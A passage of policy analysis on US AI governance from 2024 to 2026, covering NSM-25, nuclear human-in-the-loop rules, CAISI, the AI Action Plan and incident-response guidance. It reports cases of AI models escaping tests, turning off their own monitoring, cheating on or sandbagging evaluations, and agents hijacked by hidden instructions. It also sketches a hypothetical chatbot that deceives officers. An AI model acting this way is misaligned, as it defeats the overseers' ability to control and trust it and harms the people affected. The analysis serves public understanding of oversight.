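Both parties wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI. Speaker Mike Johnson said he and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had set up the task force "to ensure America continues leading in this strategic arena", according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). Romney's group put American dominance in the title of its bill. In their letter, the four senators promised that any rules would preserve the industry's advantage over foreign adversaries and not shut out new companies.

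Both parties can easily agree to address AI's weapons risks. They want to keep nerve agents from terrorists, and a senator can support safeguards for that purpose without taking a position on whether humans might one day lose control of AI. The agencies that would do the work already exist.

Concern about loss of control is hard to reconcile with a policy of staying ahead in AI. Harris and colleagues named the race between AI companies as a key cause of the danger, because it pushes them to spend on new abilities rather than safety. If they were right, a policy of staying ahead could make the problem worse. Some of their proposals, such as export controls, would both reduce the danger and help the US stay ahead, but pausing work on the most powerful models would not do both. Members of Congress may also have avoided the subject because the evidence was still thin in 2024.

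Agreement on weapons did not lead to a law. Romney had told Roll Call in June that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year, "because we move as slow as molasses". He introduced the bill about two weeks before the Congress ended, and it lapsed as he left the Senate.

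## The 2024 National Security Memorandum and its governance framework

Two months before Romney's group introduced its bill, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, had asked the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test for a wider set of risks, including what a model might do on its own. President Biden signed the memorandum, which his 2023 executive order had called for, on 24 October. The memorandum gave instructions to federal agencies and placed no duties on companies. It had a classified annex, and the White House published a companion framework the same day with rules for the agencies' own use of AI.

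### The tests

NSM-25 made AISI the government's main contact with AI developers for safety testing. Within 180 days, AISI was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It had to assess whether a model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior"
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities

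The memorandum comes closest to naming loss of control in the last two abilities. "Malicious behavior" would cover a model that a hacker releases on a hospital's network and that then picks its own targets, but it may not cover a model that hides its abilities from testers, since that model might not be attacking anyone. AISI could still have tested for deception, because the memorandum let it add other risks and listed "system autonomy" among the subjects of its long-term testing programme. The fourth ability is dangerous because switching off a model would achieve little if it had already built and released others.

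NSM-25 defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on widely accepted public benchmarks. Unlike a compute threshold, this definition doesn't go out of date as training methods improve, but it is vaguer because it doesn't specify how near the cutting edge a system must be.

AISI also had to write guidance for developers within 180 days. The memorandum listed five topics for it, including how to measure biological, chemical and cyber abilities and how to prevent misuse, but not autonomy. If AISI or another agency found that a model "could be used to harm public safety significantly", AISI would send the finding and any recommendations to the developer. The words "could be used" suggest a human user. Developers did not have to follow the recommendations or agree to testing.

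Other agencies took on the tests that needed secret information. The deadlines below are calculated from the number of days the memorandum allowed.

| Subject | Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | National Security Agency (NSA) | Be able to run rapid classified tests | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department | Seek to develop rapid tests, classified and unclassified | 21 February 2025 |
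| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department | Complete first evaluations of a frontier model | 22 April 2025 |
| Chemical and biological threats | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Write a plan for future classified tests | 22 May 2025 |
| Chemical and biological threats | Energy Department | Start a pilot project with facilities for classified tests | 21 July 2025 |
| Results | AISI and Energy, separately | Report to the president, then again each year | 21 July 2025 |

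The Energy Department, which looks after the nuclear stockpile, had to finish its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model. Where appropriate, it would also test a version it had fine-tuned to perform better. Chemical and biological tests were to progress more slowly, and the plan for them had to include ways to make sure nobody mistook them for an American weapons programme. This is difficult because the work of testing whether a model can help design a pathogen can look much like the work of designing one.

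### Two kinds of danger

Biden warned that people could misuse AI against the United States, and that harm "could occur even without malicious intent" if systems lacked protections. He also wrote that the government risked losing ground to strategic competitors if it did not adopt AI with "responsible speed". Much of the White House memorandum therefore concerns matters such as visas for skilled foreigners, permits for data centres, protection from spies and simpler procurement.

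Newsday reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the policy the country's first strategy for "harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI" for national security. Biden argued for combining the two aims because good tests and standards help people adopt a technology. That argument is plausible for a system that might break down or leak secrets, but less convincing for loss of control, since Gladstone's report had named the race to build AI as a cause of that danger.

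The memorandum also gave the two aims to different officials. AISI would test frontier models as possible threats, but its job did "not extend to" judging whether they suited the government's own national security work, which was left to the agency that wanted to use the model. Agencies had to send their safety test results to AISI within 30 days, but an agency buying a model had no express duty to ask AISI whether the model had behaved badly in AISI's tests.

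### The framework's rules

The companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), covered AI used in national security systems, which are government computer systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. The framework left AI in autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

The framework listed nine prohibited uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. Some prohibitions were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. It could circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output if it warned readers of this. Others added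 little to existing law, such as a ban on "unlawfully" suppressing free speech.

The framework allowed "high-impact" uses of AI but required safeguards for them. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights or safety. The framework presumed that certain uses met this test, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or working on chemical, biological or nuclear materials that someone might unintentionally turn into a weapon.

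The list of uses presumed to be high-impact also included malicious software designed to let AI "spread autonomously", or write or rewrite code without human oversight in a way that risked unintended operation. This is the closest the framework comes to covering the self-replicating systems for which Russell had wanted a mandatory kill switch. The framework allowed agencies to deploy such software if they followed the minimum practices for high-impact AI.

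Agencies had until 22 April 2025 to begin following those practices. An agency first had to write down the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and possible failures. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency could not use the system. The agency then had to check the quality of the data and test the system in realistic conditions. Where practicable, someone outside the development team would review it. Operators needed training, including on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The agency also had to monitor the system in use and give staff a way to report problems.

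An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year and could renew the waiver. The officer had to explain in writing that the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, or, more broadly, create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to the agency's leaders immediately and to the president's national security adviser within three days. The officer could not waive the nine prohibitions.

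Breaking Defense (2024) concluded that the two documents aimed to regulate sensitive uses of AI rather than ban them, without slowing the technology race with China. That is a fair summary of the high-impact rules, though a few of the prohibitions were real bans.

### Nuclear weapons

Under one of those bans, agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose of removing a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already adopted almost the same wording.

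"Informing" covers what happens before the president's order, such as deciding whether a radar signal is an incoming missile, and "executing" covers the steps between the order and the launch. Informing matters more if RAND's researchers were right that a faulty warning is more likely to start a nuclear war than a machine that launches by itself. But the rule did not bar AI from warning systems. An officer who passes on an AI's warning counts as a human in the loop, even if he has only minutes and no way to check it.

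Members of Congress wanted a similar rule in law. In July 2024 Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues proposed an amendment to the defense bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), that would have kept a human in the loop for informing decisions as well as executing them. Congress settled on softer language that December, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it is US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. This presumably means that a person must act to cause a launch, and that merely failing to stop a machine would not count.

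| Text | Covers informing the president? | Covers carrying out the decision? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey amendment, July 2024 | Yes | Yes | A proposal only |
| Framework, October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Presidential policy until June 2026 |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Not expressly | Yes | In force as a statement of policy |
| Senate committee bill, June 2026 | No | Bans AI from the decision to launch or detonate | Not law as of October 2026 |

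Section 1638 also protects messages from commanders, since an AI that faked or misread an order could cause a launch even with a human turning the key. Congress said that AI could strengthen early warning networks, but urged particular care. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, presents it as ensuring that final authorization stays under human control. "Ensures" is too strong, because the section states only what AI "should not" do and attaches no penalty. As a statute, though, it has the advantage that a president can't revoke it. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) noted that the policy also matched what Biden and China had said in public.

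Congress may enact a firmer rule. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill on 10 June 2026 that would prohibit AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the Senate had failed to open debate on its version, for reasons unrelated to AI. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include AI safeguards in the bill.

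### Two meanings of control

The nuclear provisions are about human control, which in the framework means that a person makes or approves the government's decision. This differs from the control that people fear losing over a frontier model, which is the ability to correct or stop it.

A rule that requires human approval for each strike would stop a drone that works as intended but allow a chatbot that is scheming. Suppose a military drone chooses and hits exactly the kind of target its commanders intended, without anyone approving each strike. There is little human control in the framework's sense, but nobody has lost control of the drone. Now suppose an officer asks a chatbot to summarise the evidence before he approves each strike, and the chatbot slants its summaries to get the result it favours. The rule would allow this because a human makes every decision, even though the model is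 scheming.

Keeping a human in the loop therefore works only if the human gets honest information. Training against automation bias helps staff catch a system's mistakes, but it helps less if the system is trying to deceive them. The framework's testing and monitoring might reveal deception, though the framework includes no instruction to look for it. Biden's memorandum lists nine risks that agencies should manage in their own use of AI, including bias, poor performance, leaked data and sabotage by foreign states, but not the risk of a system working against its operators.

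Some measures serve both purposes. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would require that people be able to intervene in or shut down an autonomous weapon. Liang reported that it would also set up a database of failures, "unintended behavior" and near misses. The database could record a loss of control even if nobody had died, but it would cover military systems, not a model that misbehaved inside a private laboratory.

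### Objections

The American Civil Liberties Union complained in October 2024 that the framework left national security agencies to police themselves. The text supports this. The Chief AI Officer had to promote AI within the agency and remove barriers to its use, but also granted waivers and usually chaired the board that oversaw the agency's AI. The officer could also carry out the "independent" review of a new system if not directly involved in developing it. The annual list of high-impact uses went to the national security adviser. The public would get the number of waivers, lists of any prohibited or high-impact categories that departments added, and yearly oversight reports, though agencies could withhold classified parts of the lists and reports. Secrecy makes some of this unavoidable, but an outside inspector with a security clearance could have provided independent oversight.

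Other critics said the 2024 rules caused delay. When President Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, his White House said the earlier memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption", a description that Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) called debatable. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The paperwork could well have slowed some projects, but NSPM-11 gives no example of a system that the 2024 rules delayed. The minimum practices took effect three months after Trump returned to office, so his officials decided how strictly to apply them and when to grant waivers.

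The new memorandum also drew a civil liberties objection from EPIC, a privacy group. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

### What agencies carried out, and what replaced it

Biden's White House issued the framework on time, and AISI began its assigned tasks before he left office. AISI published test results for two models in late 2024. Anthropic had released one of them, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two days before Biden signed NSM-25, so only the test of OpenAI's o1 could have been a response to the memorandum. AISI tested the models' ability to do AI development, but not their ability to make other models with dangerous abilities. It never finalized the guidance it drafted in January 2025.

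Every deadline in the table of tests fell after Trump took office on 20 January 2025. It isn't publicly clear whether the NSA and the Energy Department met theirs, and if they did, the results are probably secret.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order that day but left the memorandum in place. NSM-25 therefore relied on definitions from a revoked order, including that of a dual-use foundation model, which covered evading human control. Klare (2026) wrote in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Trump issued a second order three days later, directing officials to terminate all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI. NSM-25 was still formally in force 16 months later, however, because ending it required Trump to rescind it.

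On 5 June 2026, Trump issued a memorandum that "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it, because Biden had ordered the framework in NSM-25. The prohibitions, minimum practices and limits on waivers therefore no longer bind agencies unless another law or policy repeats them. AISI's testing tasks under NSM-25 also ended, though an executive order he had signed three days earlier set up a different kind of voluntary testing.

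Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". That description understates the urgency of Biden's memorandum, since Biden also treated delay as a danger. Klare saw the June directives as more cautious, but he was comparing them with Trump's 2025 policies.

Trump kept some concern with control. The White House now requires national security AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. But it also wants to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. That protects a mission if a vendor changes its mind, but it could remove a safeguard if the developer is the first to notice that its model is misbehaving.

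The public text of the new memorandum has no nuclear provision, so section 1638 is the main rule left from 2024 on AI and nuclear launch decisions. Trump gave officials until 3 September 2026 to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, update Directive 3000.09 and issue a classified annex. The annex could contain a nuclear rule like Biden's without the public being able to know.

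## The 2025 change of policy, the AI Action Plan and CAISI

President Trump set out his own AI policy on 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's executive order. Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is two pages long in the Federal Register. It makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In the order, Trump described the problem as government policy that held the industry back, and did not mention weapons, accidents or any other danger from AI.

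In his order, Trump told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to identify actions that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where appropriate. Klare's summary, that the order told officials to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI, is a bit too strong. An action could survive if it didn't obstruct American dominance, as the AI Safety Institute did under another name. The order also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan, but it placed no duty on companies.

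### The administration's case

On 11 February, Vice President J.D. Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He argued that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, repeats those words.

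Trump's advisers on science (Michael Kratsios), AI (David Sacks) and national security (Marco Rubio) signed the plan's introduction. They compared the competition over AI to the space race, and wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan says AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

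The point about incumbents is a good one, and Ng and Durbin had made versions of it in 2023. The evidence of a burden is weaker. The main duty Biden's order placed on AI developers was to answer the government's questions, which Commerce estimated would take them little time. "Foreshadowed" is a fair word for the complaint, since most of the harm would have come from rules Biden might have added later.

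The advisers also didn't answer the Gladstone report's argument that the race between AI companies is itself dangerous. If that is right, rules that slow everyone down a little could be worthwhile even for the country in the lead. The administration could correctly reply that American rules would not slow China, but that doesn't address competition among American companies.

### CAISI and "demonstrable risks"

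On 3 June 2025, between the speech and the plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". He then promised that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvao (2025) of Harvard's Kennedy School rightly called this language "somewhat contradictory". The complaint is also odd because the institute had never limited anyone, as it had only voluntary guidelines and non-binding agreements.

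Under its new mandate, CAISI develops voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with AI companies and leads unclassified tests of their models. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The Department of Commerce says that in its tests CAISI "will focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

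A risk is "demonstrable" if somebody can show it, even if the harm hasn't happened yet. Nobody had built a biological weapon with a chatbot's help when Lutnick made his announcement, but testers could measure how much a chatbot helped with related laboratory work. By the same standard, a test in which a model tries to switch off its own monitoring, as o1 had sometimes done in Apollo Research's tests, demonstrates a risk. The words "such as" also leave the list open, so the phrase doesn't rule out work on loss of control. But all three examples are things that people do with a model, and an official looking there for priorities would find nothing about the model's own behaviour. The list omits nuclear weapons as well, probably because the Energy Department is responsible for those tests.

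CAISI still formally had a broader job, because Biden's national security memorandum, which included a test for autonomous malicious behaviour, had not yet been replaced. Lutnick's statement does not mention the memorandum.

CAISI's mandate requires it to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI. A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a model misbehave when it receives a secret signal. The mandate therefore covers a Chinese model that conceals what it is doing, but it does not expressly cover an American model that learned to deceive its developer. Training that rewards behavior that looks right can produce deception in either country's models.

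People disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, whose group had supported Romney's bill, treated the new centre as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". A month after the announcement, Carvao described a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. The tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks continued, so MacKenzie was right about most of the daily work. The institute's draft guidelines had already left out loss of control, so CAISI had less work on that subject to abandon than one might assume from the change of name.

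### The Action Plan on dangerous models

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* classes the plan as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector. The plan consists mostly of recommended tasks for agencies, on subjects from power lines to apprenticeships. It never names loss of control, deception by AI systems or catastrophe as a risk. In the introduction, the advisers promised to prevent misuse and theft and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which could cover almost any risk.

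The AI Action Plan's main passage on dangerous models is in its chapter on international diplomacy and security. The White House warned there that the strongest models could soon create "novel national security risks", such as cyberattacks, CBRNE weapons (CBRN plus explosives) and new security vulnerabilities. It wanted CAISI to test frontier models for these risks together with their developers. It reasoned that because America leads in AI, the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have.

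That is a sensible reason to test what models can do, because rivals can build models that do the same things. It gives officials less reason to test whether an American model obeys its developer. The table compares the plan with the three examples in the 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model.

| Example in the 2023 definition | Closest wording in the Action Plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|
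| Making it much easier for non-experts to develop, obtain or use CBRN weapons | "Development" of CBRNE weapons | Adds explosives and covers experts, but mentions only development |
| Enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many targets | "Cyberattacks" | Broader, with no mention of automation or scale |
| Permitting the evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation | "Backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems | No counterpart for American models |

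A developer whose model met the 2023 definition could be required to report, while the plan's tests depend on the developer's cooperation. The White House also encouraged open-weight models and left the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan contains no step for stopping the release of an open model, even if CAISI found beforehand that it could help someone make a nerve agent.

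In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Charlie Bullock (2025) put the plan's passage on testing first among the parts that excited him and his colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI. He added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the plan "a breath of fresh air" and liked that it took the risks seriously without letting them dominate.

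### Research on control, and plans for failure

The plan comes closest to discussing loss of control in its research programme. The White House acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", that engineers often can't explain a particular output, and that this makes a system's behaviour hard to predict. It concluded that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Russell and Bourgon had concluded from the same observation that people might lose control of AI.

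The plan's remedy is a programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It covers interpretability (working out from a model's internal numbers why it behaves as it does), adversarial robustness (a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail) and "AI control systems", which the plan does not define. Safety researchers use "control" for methods that keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its work. Officials could read the phrase that way and fund research on scheming without using the word, or they could read it as ordinary reliability engineering.

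Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie's group, described this research as "at the heart" of the plan in an analysis of the plan's more forward-looking parts. That overstates the research's place in the plan, since the passage on it fills less than a page and gives no budget. A more critical article in Insurance Journal (2025) argued that the White House had missed how artificial general intelligence and superintelligence would make the problem of opaque models worse.

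The White House also wanted agencies and companies to limit the damage "if systems fail". It asked NIST and CAISI to work with industry so that the standards, plans and equipment of incident response teams would cover AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was to add AI to its instructions for federal agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security was to set up a centre for sharing information about threats. The word "fail" is broad enough to cover loss of control, since a system can fail by doing something nobody asked for as well as by crashing. But the plan only encourages the "responsible sharing" of information about vulnerabilities and includes no duty to report incidents, which Blumenthal had raised in 2023.

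The strictest safety measure in the plan applies to DNA rather than to AI models. Some companies make genetic material to order, and a person who got a pathogen's design from a chatbot might need to buy from one. The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to use only suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. It asked for enforcement instead of voluntary promises, and for a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. This is a good measure because it addresses the step from knowledge to weapon, which RAND and NIST had both described as hard, and it works no matter which model the customer used. However, a buyer without federal money could still go to a supplier that skips these checks.

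The White House gave NIST a narrow order to revise its risk framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST could comply and still keep the framework's advice to stop work on a system when catastrophic risks are present, because that advice doesn't depend on any of those subjects.

### Tests of Chinese models

The White House had also asked for evaluations of foreign AI, and CAISI published one of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

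BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports the main figures from CAISI's evaluation. Malicious prompts were 12 times more likely to hijack agents built on one DeepSeek model than agents built on American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents carried out phishing attacks, ran malware and stole data. When testers used jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

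Hijacking is an attack from outside, and jailbreaking is misuse. A model that repeats party narratives behaves badly by American standards, but it is presumably doing what its makers or its government want, so nobody has lost control of it. None of these results shows what a model does when nobody is attacking, misusing or steering it.

The gap between 94 and 8 percent is also weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than it seems. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a determined user can remove the refusals anyway. The model's capability matters more for such a user, and CAISI found DeepSeek less capable than the US models. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) noted that the CAISI report called Chinese models "adversary AI", which gives some idea of the report's purpose.

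CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April 2026, and then GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. The Action Plan had called American models a preview of what adversaries would have, and these comparisons suggest a lag of about four to six months.

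GLM-5.2 would help develop software attacks, and it refused fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models. But it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open models. Like the findings on DeepSeek, these concern people who attack or misuse the model.

### From hijacked agents to disobedient ones

For most of this period CAISI treated AI agent security as protection against outsiders. A 2026 CAISI post on agent hijacking described how an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or code repository that an agent will read during a task. The agent may then follow those instructions and, for example, send the attacker the user's private data. Better defences against hidden instructions would do little about an agent that ignores everyone's instructions, which is a different problem from obeying the wrong person.

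CAISI's research came closer to that problem in "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", a blog post on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page, because a model can cheat on a test without any attacker. The post opens with the purpose of evaluations, which suggests that CAISI was mostly concerned with whether its measurements were reliable. In a March 2026 report on monitoring AI after release, NIST (2026) drew on three CAISI workshops and noted repeated calls for more guidance, including on how to monitor incidents.

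The bigger change came on 16 October 2026, when NIST's centre published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* with two security agencies, NSA and CISA. Several companies had disclosed that summer that their agents had broken out of tests. The centre was by then called CAISSI, because Trump had told agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI in official documents. *Key Practices* sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST presented it as progress on the Action Plan's incident-response recommendation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

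In this guidance, an "SI control incident" is one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in ordinary cybersecurity a computer system is the target. Examples that don't involve hacking include operating machinery without permission, contacting outsiders and making unauthorized payments.

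The definition sets no minimum severity apart from the word "significant". A model copying itself to an outside server during a test would qualify even if engineers deleted the copy before it hurt anyone. The agencies also defined a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Scheming is harder to classify. An agent tampering with its monitors clearly qualifies, but a model deliberately doing badly on a test may not, because it is unclear whether holding back counts as an action.

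| Stage | Some of the advice |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need, send their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and watch for ways an agent could copy model weights |
| Detect | Define what each agent may do, plant decoys that expose an agent outside its limits, and attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | Preserve evidence, and have rules for shutting agents down after unintended activity or a failure of the monitors |
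| Recover | Check that monitoring, network limits and shutdown work before restarting agents |
| Report | Work with affected parties, share incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible |

The agencies advised developers to design their controls expecting that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Two years earlier, NTIA had called evasion of control an "as-yet speculative risk". The guidance does not require companies to report an escape. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that companies should also meet existing legal requirements, such as any duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA.

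An executive at the security firm Mitiga criticized the guidance in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counted about 30 cases that four AI companies had disclosed between July and October, about half of which had reached somebody outside the company. Those outsiders were not training or testing agents, so the guidance isn't written for them. He also objected that the definition leaves out agents that an attacker has hijacked. His firm has an interest in selling protection to victims, but the guidance's text supports him on both points.

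Excluding hijacking is reasonable in principle, because cybersecurity rules already deal with attackers. But it could be awkward in practice, because an agent acting on hidden instructions and an agent acting on its own may look the same in the records at first. A company might not know for days whether it has had a control incident.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, reports that more than 400 people took part in a workshop that May on attacks against AI systems and on harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split its main incident guide into two parts, one for cyberattacks and the other for misuse and unintended behaviour. Participants warned that an agent's failure might unfold faster than people can respond, which would be a problem for any plan that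 relies on a human to shut the agent down.

### A small centre with more to do

The October guidance did not change CAISI's mandate. On the centre's page in November 2026, NIST still gave "demonstrable risks" as the focus of its tests, with the same three examples. By then companies had demonstrated loss of control several times, so officials can no longer cite that standard as a reason to leave it off the list.

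ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre hired a director in April 2026, but he lost the job within days. His successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The centre had also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

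Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently begun informally directing the centre's staff. Critics feared that politics could lead officials to alter or withhold findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and funding. The centre has stopped publishing, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has interfered.

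The agreements have the same weakness, because CAISI can test an American company's model only if the company agrees. The main evaluations it has published since it was renamed concern Chinese models. Its other agreements are narrower. NIST lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration on evaluating AI that federal agencies buy. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) complained that safety claims about AI still rely "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. The complaint overlooks government testing, but that testing does little to address it when outsiders can't read the results.

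On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte, who had chaired the 2024 task force, that would establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

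## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

CAISI's tests of American models are voluntary. On 29 September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would make testing compulsory and assign it to the Energy Department, which already oversees the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. It defines both loss of control and scheming, neither of which the senators had named in their 2023 outline.

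### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

The duties would apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold but let the Commerce Secretary change it. Under the bill, the Energy Secretary could only propose a new definition, and Congress would have to pass a joint resolution before it took effect. This would protect small companies from a sudden extension of the rules, but it would slow the government's response if somebody trained a dangerous model with less computing power.

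Developers would have to take part in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program and give the Secretary any materials needed to run it. The Secretary could ask for:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the model's weights
- its "interface engine" (possibly a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model)
- details of its architecture and training

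This goes well beyond the 2023 order, which required companies to describe how they guarded their weights but not to hand them over. The bill has no rules on how the department must protect what it receives, which is surprising because a copy of every leading American model would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

A developer that failed to comply could not sell a system or give outsiders access to it, including by publishing its weights. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The bill includes no procedure for imposing the fine or appealing it.

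To comply with the Act, a developer only has to take part in the testing and provide what the Secretary requests, regardless of the test results. A developer could still sell a model that tried to deceive its testers in every trial.

The bill gives the department no power to approve or reject a model, which some press accounts missed. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described fines for operating a tool "without government clearance", and the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote that developers would submit information for "testing and approval". Even without approval power, officials could delay a release, because they could keep asking for materials and would have no deadline for finishing their tests. Romney's 2024 bill would have let officials prohibit a release, but only over weapons and hacking. Testers under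 Hawley and Blumenthal's bill could look for deception but could not act on it.

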